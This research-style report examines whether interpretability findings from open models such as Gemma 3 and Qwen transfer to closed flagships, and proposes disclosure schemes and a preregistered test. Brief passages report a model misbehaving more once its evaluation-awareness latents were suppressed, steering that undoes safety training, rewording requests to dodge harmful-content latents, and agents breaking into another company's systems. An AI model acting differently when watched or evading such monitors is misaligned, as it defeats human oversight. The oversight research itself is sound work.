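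This differs from the pattern in Pythia, probably because the tasks are harder. It also means that a circuit's absence from a small open model is weak evidence that a flagship lacks it, since the circuit may develop only at a larger size. A circuit that is present at several sizes and becomes more reliable with each increase in size is a good candidate for transfer. But no study of this kind has used transcoders on open models with more than 14 billion parameters, partly because few large models have them.

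The model size at which planning appears also depends on the test. When Maar and colleagues steered models towards a different noun at the end of a question, the choice between "a" and "an" changed to match in all 23 models, including those with only about a billion parameters. Small models may be able to use a plan they are given even when they rarely form one themselves.

### Google's and Alibaba's own flagships

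The most direct test of transfer would be to check a Gemma Scope finding on Gemini, or a Qwen-Scope finding on a closed Qwen model. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor Alibaba appears to have published such a test, though they may have run some privately.

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Callum McDougall and Nanda, took part in the rhyming study by Maar and colleagues. That study took a finding from Claude and examined it in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, including the 27B model, but not in Gemini. In the workspace commentary, Nanda writes that he would like to build a J-lens for auditing Gemini and expects it to be moderately useful. This would be method transfer, and it was still a plan in July 2026.

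Alibaba's published tests of Qwen-Scope also stayed with open models and include nothing on Qwen3-Max.

The absence matters because only these two companies have both a recent official suite and a closed flagship. Anthropic has published the most detailed circuits for a closed model, but there is no open-weight Claude to compare them with. In one respect, the six comparisons are a harder test than comparing open and closed models from the same company, since models from different companies have less in common. If two-hop recall looks similar in Claude, Gemma and Llama, there is little reason to expect Gemini to differ. For less common findings, there is too little evidence from other companies' models to support a similar guess.

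### Which comparisons get published

Successful replications are easier to publish than failed ones, so the published record probably makes transfer look more common than it is. Suppose researchers test ten findings and five transfer. If they publish four of the successes but only one of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

Most of the known failures have appeared in places less formal than research papers. The GPT-2 failure was reported in a forum post, and the failed rhyme and arithmetic tests on Qwen are in an invited commentary that is positive overall. Hanna and Ameisen published their negative result on backward planning in a research paper, but alongside positive results on simpler tasks.

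Failures are also easier to explain away than successes. When an experiment fails, the researcher can blame the dictionary, the size of the model or a mistake in the code. Any of these may be the real reason, but they make it hard to count a negative result against a claim. Few people question the tool after a success, although a steering effect can also be misleading, as the swap of France and Paris shows.

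Before anyone tries to replicate a finding from a closed model, its developers have already chosen which prompts to show, and outsiders cannot try others. Good examples can be rare. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, latents for rivers were active before Gemma 2 2B completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

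Their two-hop experiment is much less open to this problem because they fixed the list of 100 questions in advance, reported every result, and explained the three misses. Anthropic could run the same list on Claude, and Google on Gemini, and publish the counts without releasing any weights or dictionaries.

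## How does a flagship differ in ways that affect a dictionary?

Until Google or Alibaba publishes such a test, outsiders have to judge whether findings transfer by looking at the known differences between flagships and open models. Flagships are larger, some use a different kind of layer, and they get more training in long reasoning and tool use. Each of these differences can change what a dictionary captures. Differences in the dictionaries' own width and sparsity can also look like differences between the models.

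### The dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

The best public evidence about scale dates from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs of different widths on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE for one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model.

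| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet (largest SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16 million | 34 million |
| Dead latents | 7% | About 65% |
| Latents still in use | About 15 million | About 12 million |
| Reported quality | Loss equal to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute | At least 65% of variance explained |

The Claude dictionary has twice as many latents but fewer working ones. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. The true number of working latents may be somewhat higher, because a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually count as dead.

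The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on the lenient comparison with zeroed activations, even though the table shows a large loss of performance. The dictionary could be missing whatever sets a flagship apart from a much weaker model.

OpenAI also fitted a formula for how the error on GPT-4 depends on the number of latents, n, and the number active per token, k:

FVU ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

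With k = 100, this simplifies to about 2.0 × n^(−0.21) + 0.18. The formula then gives these values for the widths in Gemma Scope 2 and for OpenAI's largest SAE:

| Latents | FVU on GPT-4, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.44 |
| 256,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.29 |
| 16 million | 0.24 |

Halving the first term takes about 27 times as many latents. The second term does not depend on n, so widening the dictionary does not reduce it. OpenAI's researchers had not expected this floor and suggest that activations may contain structure or noise that a sparse list of directions cannot describe.

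The team also trained SAEs on smaller models from the GPT-4 family. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents helped them less. A dictionary as wide as Gemma Scope 2's would therefore probably describe a flagship less well than Gemma Scope 2 describes Gemma 3.

Neither company thought it had come close to a full list of features. OpenAI wrote that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of latents. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short, and expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more compute than training the model.

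### Why rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Similarly, chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

A latent reduces the reconstruction error only on tokens where its concept is present, so training favours common concepts. Suppose that a city comes up once in 10,000 tokens and a borough once in 2 million, and that a latent for either removes one unit of error each time. The average saving per token is

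- 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 for the city
- 1 / 2,000,000 = 0.0000005 for the borough

Suppose that a second, more specific latent for the city would remove only 0.01 units each time. It would still remove an average of 0.000001 units per token, twice as much as the borough's latent. Training would therefore give the city a second latent before it gave the borough its first. Something like this happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the number of San Francisco latents rose from one to two to eleven as the dictionaries grew, while many boroughs still had none.

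Templeton and colleagues measured the effect on cities, elements, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The next table applies this rule to the two invented examples and to a pesticide that appears once in a billion tokens.

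| Dictionary | Working latents | Frequency needed for an even chance | Probably has a latent for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, narrowest | 16,000 | 1 in 16,000 | City |
| Gemma Scope 2, widest at every layer | 256,000 | 1 in 256,000 | City |
| Gemma Scope 2, widest at four layers | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | City |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | City, borough |

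The figures for Gemma Scope 2 are rough because they depend on the assumptions that all its latents work and that the rule also holds for JumpReLU and Matryoshka training, which Templeton and colleagues did not use. Qwen-Scope's widest dictionaries, with about 131,000 latents, would fall between the first two rows.

None of these dictionaries is likely to have a latent for the pesticide. To have one, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents and far more training text. OpenAI trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which the pesticide would come up only about 40 times.

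The suites are therefore much more useful for comparing common concepts than rare ones. If a search of Gemma Scope 2 finds no latent for an unusual hacking technique, Gemma and Gemini may still represent it. A model can also express a rare concept by combining common ones. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

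Outsiders may be able to find rare concepts by training a dictionary on specialized text instead of making it wider. If that text mentions the pesticide once in 1,000 tokens, even 16,000 latents should be enough. But this works only if what matters is how often the concept appears in the dictionary's training text, rather than in the model's own training data. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which matters because their dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's training data.

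### Different models or different dictionaries?

The three Claude dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the model cannot be the reason they differ. The two larger dictionaries split San Francisco into more latents and also have a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. If the smallest dictionary had come from Gemma and the largest from Gemini, a reader might have concluded that only Gemini represented the city in detail or connected it with earthquakes.

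Comparing latents one by one makes this mistake likely. Suppose a broad latent in one dictionary fires on 1,100 tokens, and eleven narrow latents in another each fire on a different 100 of those tokens. Together, the eleven fire on exactly the same tokens as the broad one, but a program that looks for pairs would report a poor match because each narrow latent covers only about 9% of them.

Sparsity has a similar effect. In the worked example from the first section, either one latent or two could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6), and the sparsity penalty determined which. A dictionary with an L0 of 10 can therefore show a shorter list of causes than one with an L0 of 100 for the same computation.

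Researchers can use Gemma Scope 2 to measure how much the choice of dictionary affects a result, because it has four dictionaries for every layer, covering two widths and two target values of L0. They can repeat an analysis with all four before comparing Gemma with another model. If switching dictionaries on Gemma changes the result as much as switching models does, researchers can't attribute the difference to the models. Suppressing a group of related latents instead of a single one, and comparing the effects on behaviour, also helps because those effects depend less on how each dictionary divides a concept.

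Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in the 14B Qwen3 model than in the 0.6B one, and this probably reflects a difference between the models rather than their transcoders. Each transcoder had 163,840 latents, whatever the size of the model. If larger models need more latents, the transcoders probably describe the 14B model less completely, which should have made planning harder to find there. The 14B model was also better at choosing "an" before "accountant", which anyone can check without a dictionary.

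### Mixture-of-experts layers

In Gemma 3's dense models, every token passes through the same MLP in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3 Pro, from the generation before the current flagship, as a sparse mixture-of-experts model.

This should matter least for SAEs on the residual stream, which read the running total after the experts have added their outputs. The standard training method needs no change. *Qwen-Scope* uses it on two mixture-of-experts models, and Arditi uses it on gpt-oss-20b. Neuronpedia shows how the gpt-oss latents respond to chat and other text. These releases show that ordinary SAEs can be trained on mixture-of-experts models, but not that they work as well as on dense ones.

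The problem is harder for transcoders because they have to predict an MLP's output from its input, and in a mixture-of-experts layer that mapping depends on which experts the router chooses. Two nearly identical inputs can go to different experts and produce quite different outputs.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested whether a dictionary works better when given information about which experts are running. They used one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, in which the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. Their main design gives each expert its own small dictionary of 512 latents and uses it only when that expert runs. They compared it with three alternatives. Two had a separate dictionary for the router's first choice, second choice and so on, regardless of which expert that was. The third kept one dictionary per expert but shuffled the assignment for every text.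 The table shows the share of variance in the experts' outputs that each design explains.

| Design | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per expert | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per rank, same total number of latents | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per rank, same number to choose from per token | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| One per expert, shuffled | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Compared with the first alternative, information about which expert was used helped the transcoder more than twice as much as the SAE. This makes sense because an SAE receives the expert's output, which partly reveals which expert produced it, whereas a transcoder receives only the input that all the experts share.

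Some of the advantage arises because each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so identifying the expert rules out most directions in advance. Bistras and Johnson trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with billions for the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a longer run might narrow the gap. They did not test an ordinary transcoder on the experts' combined output or check whether people can interpret the latents. For now, the result suggests that a transcoder design that works on Gemma 3 may need changes for a flagship like Gemini 3 Pro.

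Attribution graphs would change too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a preliminary look at Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which also has a shared expert in each layer that processes every token. Among the routed experts, a few had most of the influence, but in most layers the routed experts together had less influence than the shared one. If that result holds up, much of the computation would run through a part that works like a dense MLP, which existing transcoders could handle. The result could also be an artefact of how the graphs measure influence, as the paper points out.

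Individual neurons may be easier to interpret in mixture-of-experts models. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) reports that toy networks with more experts packed fewer features into each dimension, even though the total number of parameters stayed the same. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other if those experts never run on the same token.

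*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found a matching pattern in 12 real language models. It measured how well a single neuron could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the gap grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The method favours mixture-of-experts models somewhat, since it searches every expert for the best neuron and tests that neuron only on tokens sent to its expert. But the result also held for two OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters each, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, so having more neurons in total probably doesn't explain it.

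If flagships follow this pattern, interpreting their neurons directly could work better than it does on Gemma 3. Findings about particular experts are unlikely to carry over, though, because even two open mixture-of-experts models can divide the same job differently. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen3 and Mixtral and traced factual recall to a layer in each model. A single expert in that layer had a specific effect in Qwen3, but in Mixtral the effect appeared only for the whole set of experts the router had chosen.

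### Reasoning, tools and long texts

McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on pretraining text and on Gemma's replies to public chat prompts. The Qwen Team used pretraining text even for its one chat model. Flagships also have to handle long chains of reasoning, tool output and the results of their own earlier actions. Google (2026) lists reinforcement learning data alongside instructions and human preferences in a summary of Gemini's training data.

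A dictionary may lack a latent for a concept that rarely or never appears in its training text. Suppose the idea of changing a test to make faulty code pass comes up once in 50 million tokens of web text, but once in 5,000 tokens of a coding agent's transcripts. By the frequency rule, a 256,000-latent dictionary trained on web text would probably lack a latent for it, while a 16,000-latent dictionary trained on transcripts would probably have one. The same reasoning may explain why SAEs trained on pretraining text tend to lack good latents for refusal.

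Moderate differences between the data a dictionary is trained on and the data it is used on seem to do little harm. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained without chats or images, but many of their latents worked on both. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on pictures of the bridge. A latent for dialogue and assistants fired on Claude's chat format, and when Templeton and colleagues set it far below zero, Claude described itself as a person. Gemini's ability to process images is therefore not a strong reason to expect text-trained dictionaries to fail, though these few examples don't show how much such a dictionary misses.

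The other risk is that reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by creating features or giving existing ones new roles. There is less evidence on this. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o remained informative after the fine-tuning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, but that fine-tuning used narrow sets of bad answers, which is a much smaller change than extended training on reasoning and tool use.

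Dictionaries exist for some reasoning models. Goodfire trained its DeepSeek R1 SAEs directly on reasoning text, which avoids the mismatch but does not measure it. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* covers a small open reasoning model, using web and instruction text in passages of up to 8,192 tokens. No published test appears to measure how much a base model's dictionary misses when the reasoning version works through a long problem. OLMo would suit such a test because its developer also publishes the base model, and the test would not require access to a flagship.

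Context length may also be a problem. Gemini 3 Pro accepts up to a million tokens, but OpenAI trained the GPT-4 dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens and warned that this was potentially too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour. McDougall and colleagues tested Gemma Scope 2 on passages of 1,024 tokens. A dictionary trained on short passages could easily miss a feature that tracks a plan over hundreds of steps, even if the model uses that feature all the time.

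### What Gemma and Gemini have in common

Some documented links make transfer from Gemma to Gemini more likely. Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, so the two models split any text into the same tokens. Google could therefore pair their activations token by token and fit a map between them, without the alignment step that SharedSAE needed. However, a shared tokenizer does not imply shared features, because two models can process the same tokens differently.

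Distillation is a closer link. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google sampled 256 of the teacher model's output scores for each token and trained Gemma 3 to match them. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training would reward only the word that comes next in the text, "Canberra". The teacher's scores can also show how likely "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are, so the student learns more about what the teacher treats as similar. This training makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's, but the student can still compute them differently. Google's description of the method does not name the teacher, so it may or may not have been a Gemini model.

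Within the Gemma 3 family, Google trained the 27B model on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B model on 2 trillion. A fact that appears once in 10 billion tokens would appear about 1,400 times in the larger model's training data and 200 times in the smaller model's. The 1B model, one of the two with official cross-layer transcoders, is among the best suited to comparing circuits with Claude's, but it has had less chance to learn rare facts.

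The link to Gemini 2.0 may be weak evidence about later flagships. According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so it did not inherit Gemini 2.0's weights. Transfer from a base model to its chat version is so easy because the chat version inherits the base model's weights.

Newer open models are probably closer to today's flagships. Gemma 4 is related to Gemini 3 and has a mixture-of-experts version, 26B-A4B. OpenAI's gpt-oss models also use mixture-of-experts layers and were trained to reason. Both families would be better than Gemma 3 for testing the effects of architecture and reinforcement learning, but the available dictionaries for them cover few layers.

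## How could a developer let outsiders test transfer?

Google has both Gemma and Gemini, so it could privately check whether a Gemma finding holds for Gemini. For outsiders to trust the result, Google would have to disclose something they could check. Gemini's dictionary alone would be of little use to them.

### Dictionary weights without activations

An SAE's encoder takes an activation as input, and only the model can produce one. In the worked example from the first section, outsiders with only the SAE would have the three directions and the threshold of 1.8, but not the activation (1.2, 1.6). They could not tell which latents fire on a new sentence, measure FVU or added loss, or steer the model.

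The weights would still reveal the model's width, because each decoder direction has as many numbers as the model's activation vector. The angles between directions would also show which latents are close together, and rotating the whole space leaves those angles unchanged. If the latents also had labels, outsiders could take 1,000 concepts that appear in both a Gemma dictionary and the flagship's, and check whether the same pairs are close in both. A good match would be weak evidence of transfer, though, because similar training text could produce it even if the two models use the concepts differently.

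Transcoder weights would be more informative, because the dot products that link one latent to another do not depend on any text. McDougall and colleagues list finding circuits from these weights alone as an open problem. If someone solves it, outsiders could compare some of the connections in a flagship with those in Gemma. They would still miss connections that run through attention, and they could not tell which connections matter, because two latents can have a large dot product but never fire on the same text.

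If the developer released feature labels without weights, outsiders could see which concepts it thinks it has found. They could look for those concepts in Gemma, but could not check whether the labels are right.

### Why developers withhold more

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They therefore left out the model's size and the units on some plots.

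Developers worry that internal data would help rivals copy their models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that an attacker can work out a model's width from its outputs. A model scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying its final activation, a list of h numbers, by a fixed matrix. The vocabulary is much larger than h, but the lists of scores from any number of prompts span only h dimensions, so counting those dimensions reveals the width. The attack can also start from more limited data, such as the probabilities of the top few tokens. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that people can use ordinary API access to extract training data and distil a model into a copy. Latent activations would probably make distillation easier, because the copy could learn to match the original's internal state as well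 as its text.

Steering is the main safety concern. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a latent for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that its safety training would normally have prevented. Free access to steering could therefore undo part of a flagship's safety training. This is a good reason to restrict steering but a weaker reason to keep directions secret, because outsiders can't add a direction to a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Read-only access is less risky, though an attacker could use it to keep rewording a harmful request until the latents for harmful content stopped firing.

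Security also takes staff time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that companies may have few people who know how to set up safeguards for outside evaluators. They think measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit logs and on-site document rooms, can probably deal with most of the risks.

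### Five kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | What outsiders could establish | Cost to the developer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of in-house replications | That a finding held in tests the developer chose | Low | Selective reporting |
| Feature browser without weights | Whether labels fit the examples shown | Low | Examples may expose private training text |
| Latent activations for submitted text | Whether latents fire where their labels predict | Moderate, for a secure service | Copying; help with jailbreaks |
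| Shared dictionary or fitted map, with its error | How much of the flagship's activity the open sibling's latents can describe | Moderate, for running both models on the same text | A good average can hide failures on particular concepts |
| Matched dictionaries for several model sizes | Whether an effect grows or shrinks with size | High, for a set of dictionaries per model | The trend may not continue up to the flagship |

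Anthropic already publishes in-house replications. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme-planning analysis from Claude 3.5 Haiku on the much newer Claude Opus 4.6. They again found signs at the line break that the model was planning the word "rabbit", and confirmed them by steering. The finding carried over between two closed models, although the test used the same couplet.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also tested it by suppressing latents related to evaluations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then said much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discussed these experiments within days of the release, but outsiders could not rerun them and do not know how many other tests Anthropic ran.

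A browser lets outsiders check individual labels. Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet shows the texts that activate a latent most, along with a larger random sample of its activations. The random sample matters because Templeton and colleagues found that latents fit their labels less well when they fire weakly. But the browser shows only texts on which the latent fired, so outsiders cannot use it to find texts the latent missed. Neuronpedia's *Qwen-Scope* page has a similar limit, since visitors can browse the latents of Qwen3.5 2B but the search that would run new text through the model is switched off. Researchers can download Qwen and run the text themselves, which they could not do with a closed flagship.

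If a service returned latent activations, outsiders could run their own text through it to look for cases that a latent misses. Charnock and colleagues class access to hidden activations as "grey-box", between output-only access and full access to the model.

Opening one layer to outsiders may be enough for some purposes. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and gave the networks increasing access to the models' internals. Only the first hidden layer they opened was crucial. Detecting lies is a different task from testing transfer, so a developer would still need to check that the layer it opens contains the features being tested.

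A developer offering such a service should not publish the dictionary's decoder, because users could run the returned latent activations through it and approximately rebuild the model's internal state.

A read-only service shows when a latent fires, but not how it affects the model's output. Anthropic once let the public test a latent's effect on a closed model. According to its *Interpretability info sheet*, for 24 hours users could talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge latent amplified. Users chose the prompts, while Anthropic chose the latent and the strength. A developer could offer a longer list of harmless latents in the same way, with little risk of misuse.

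Outsiders could also train and label a shared dictionary on open models, then freeze it. The developer would attach its flagship and publish the error. It could not choose latents to suit the flagship, because they would already be fixed. Ognev and colleagues ran an open test of this kind, in which latent activations computed from Llama 3.2 explained 78.6% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations, compared with 82.5% for those computed from Gemma itself. Both figures were measured with active latents selected jointly across all four models. The same two figures for Gemma and Gemini would measure how much information the models share, but not whether they use it in the same way.

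The developer could keep the fitted map private and publish its error, which reveals much less. A map from Gemma's activations to Gemini's would reveal Gemini's width and let anyone produce rough Gemini activations by running Gemma. The developer should break the error down by concept, ideally with a description of what the shared dictionary misses, as in the atlas by Wu and Che.

Outsiders could study trends across model sizes if the developer released matched dictionaries for several of them. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In larger models, these heads appeared earlier in training, and their attention to the previous token peaked higher. This pattern was consistent across random seeds, but the heads' positions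 in the model were less consistent. Trends in what a component does may therefore be more useful for predicting a flagship than trends in where it is.

A trend measured with the published suites ends at 27 or 35 billion parameters and has to be extrapolated to the flagship. Developers usually keep a flagship's size secret, so outsiders would not know how far to extrapolate. A developer could help by publishing results from one or two smaller closed models, even without releasing their dictionaries.

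### An illustrative test

In-house replication requires few resources and reveals few secrets, but the developer chooses what to test and what to report. The design below is illustrative, and no developer has agreed to it. The developer would still run the experiments, but outsiders would decide in advance what to test and what to report.

1. **Find candidates.** Outsiders use Gemma Scope 2 to find latents whose suppression changes a measurable behaviour in the chat versions of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. They keep a finding only if it holds in all three models and on a second collection of text.
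2. **Write predictions.** They write 60 predictions, each with several hundred texts that do or do not contain the concept, 200 test prompts, and an expected effect. One might read: "Removing the direction for scam emails makes the model less likely to answer yes when asked whether a scam email is suspicious."
3. **Freeze the list.** They publish the predictions and scoring rules with a timestamp. They keep the test prompts secret for now but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that everyone can later verify that the prompts did not change.
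4. **Find the directions.** For each concept, the developer subtracts the flagship's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. It uses half of the texts for this and the other half to check that the direction detects the concept. If the check fails, the prediction is unscoreable.
5. **Run the test.** The outsiders hand over the prompts. The developer removes each direction, measures the change in the flagship's answers, and repeats the measurement with 99 random directions.
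6. **Publish everything.** The developer releases the effect, the control results and the verdict for all 60 predictions. It does not release directions, activations or the model's width.

Researchers have already used parts of this procedure on open models. The second text collection in step 1 follows the example of *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), which found that a pattern involving line breaks did not hold on a second collection and limited its claim to the first. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) froze its predictions before the data existed and never counted an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including failures, but withholds ten of the frozen files for now.

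Step 4 does not require a dictionary for the flagship, because the labelled texts are used to locate the concept there. It does need many texts. When Templeton and colleagues computed directions from only a few examples, most of the directions failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet as expected.

Removing a random direction would be too weak a control. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, it removes on average only about 1/5,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing almost any real concept would have a larger effect. Each control should instead add a random vector equal in length to the change made by removing the concept. A prediction passes if removing the concept produces the expected effect more strongly than at least 95 of the 99 controls do. If the concept's direction were no different from a random one, the prediction would pass 5% of the time.

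Random directions are still a fairly weak control, because they may not correspond to anything the model uses. The developer should therefore also publish the effects of removing directions for several unrelated concepts. If removing the cooking direction changes answers about scam emails as much as removing the scam-email direction does, the result is weak evidence that the scam-email direction is specific to scam emails.

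The main test would take 60 × 200 × 100 = 1.2 million short runs of the flagship, a small number for a company that serves a popular chatbot. Using only yes-or-no questions would keep each run short. Suppressing concepts instead of amplifying them, and leaving out dangerous subjects, would reduce the risk of misuse.

Outsiders would still have to trust the developer to report its results honestly. Goyal and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In their tests on small classifiers, access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting this, and outsiders would lack that access here. As a partial check, the developer could run the same code on Gemma 3 27B, since anyone can repeat that run. This would catch mistakes in the code but not false results for the flagship.

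A developer could offer a stronger check by letting a few outsiders rerun some of the predictions on its premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. OpenAI recently allowed a limited visit of this kind. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. In a transfer test, outsiders would need to run the flagship and report any failures, because the replication rate would be meaningless if the developer redacted them.

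### Reading the replication rate

Suppose that 48 of the 60 predictions are scoreable and 36 of those pass. The replication rate is 36/48 = 75%, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 48) = 0.0625.

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 63% to 87%. If no finding transferred, we would expect only two or three of the 48 to pass by chance, so this result would be strong evidence that many do transfer.

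The 12 unscoreable predictions add uncertainty. The rate would be 36/60 = 60% if all of them had failed and 48/60 = 80% if all had passed. Both figures should appear next to the main one, since a direction may be hard to find because the flagship lacks the feature.

The standard error also assumes that the predictions are independent. Suppose the 48 predictions cover 12 topics, with four related predictions each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.5. They then carry about as much information as 48 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 19 independent predictions, and the interval widens to 56% to 94%. Covering many topics is therefore better than testing one topic in many ways.

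The pass rate on Gemma 3 27B is the baseline. Outsiders chose these findings because they worked on Gemma, and some will have looked stronger than they are by luck. If 45 of the 48 pass on Gemma with the new prompts, the baseline is 94%, so the drop to 75% is measured from 94% rather than 100%.

The overall rate also depends on which findings the outsiders chose. This invented breakdown of the same 48 results uses Wilson confidence intervals, which are more reliable for small groups.

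| Kind of finding | Passed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concepts | 22 of 24 | 92% | 74–98% |
| Intermediate steps in reasoning | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| Rare concepts | 6 of 12 | 50% | 25–75% |

The last row is the relevant one for whether a rare safety-related finding holds in the flagship, but its interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many rare concepts. Even a passing result would not show that the two models' circuits match.

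### What the suites already supply

The published suites provide much of what outsiders need for the first three steps. Each latent has a fixed identifier, so outsiders can specify which one a prediction came from. On Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page, readers can look up a latent by model, dictionary and index number. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* model card gives code for loading a dictionary by its release and name. Anyone can then rerun the Gemma experiment and reject a prediction whose evidence does not replicate, before the developer spends time on it.

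These addresses do not match across models. Latent 5,000 in a dictionary for the 4B model has no particular connection to latent 5,000 in one for the 27B model, so outsiders have to match latents by the texts that activate them and by their effects. A shared dictionary would avoid this.

McDougall and colleagues also trained all the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with the same learning rate and batch size, so differences in results between model sizes, such as 4B and 27B, are less likely to come from the training recipe. Alibaba Cloud likewise says it trained the Qwen-Scope dictionaries on samples of 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data.

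Outsiders could rehearse the whole test now with a large open model in place of the flagship. They could freeze predictions from the three Gemma models, have a separate team test them on DeepSeek R1, and publish the replication rate. This would show whether the scoring rules work and give developers a realistic estimate of the cost. It would also provide a replication rate for two unrelated model families to compare with a later result for Gemma and Gemini.
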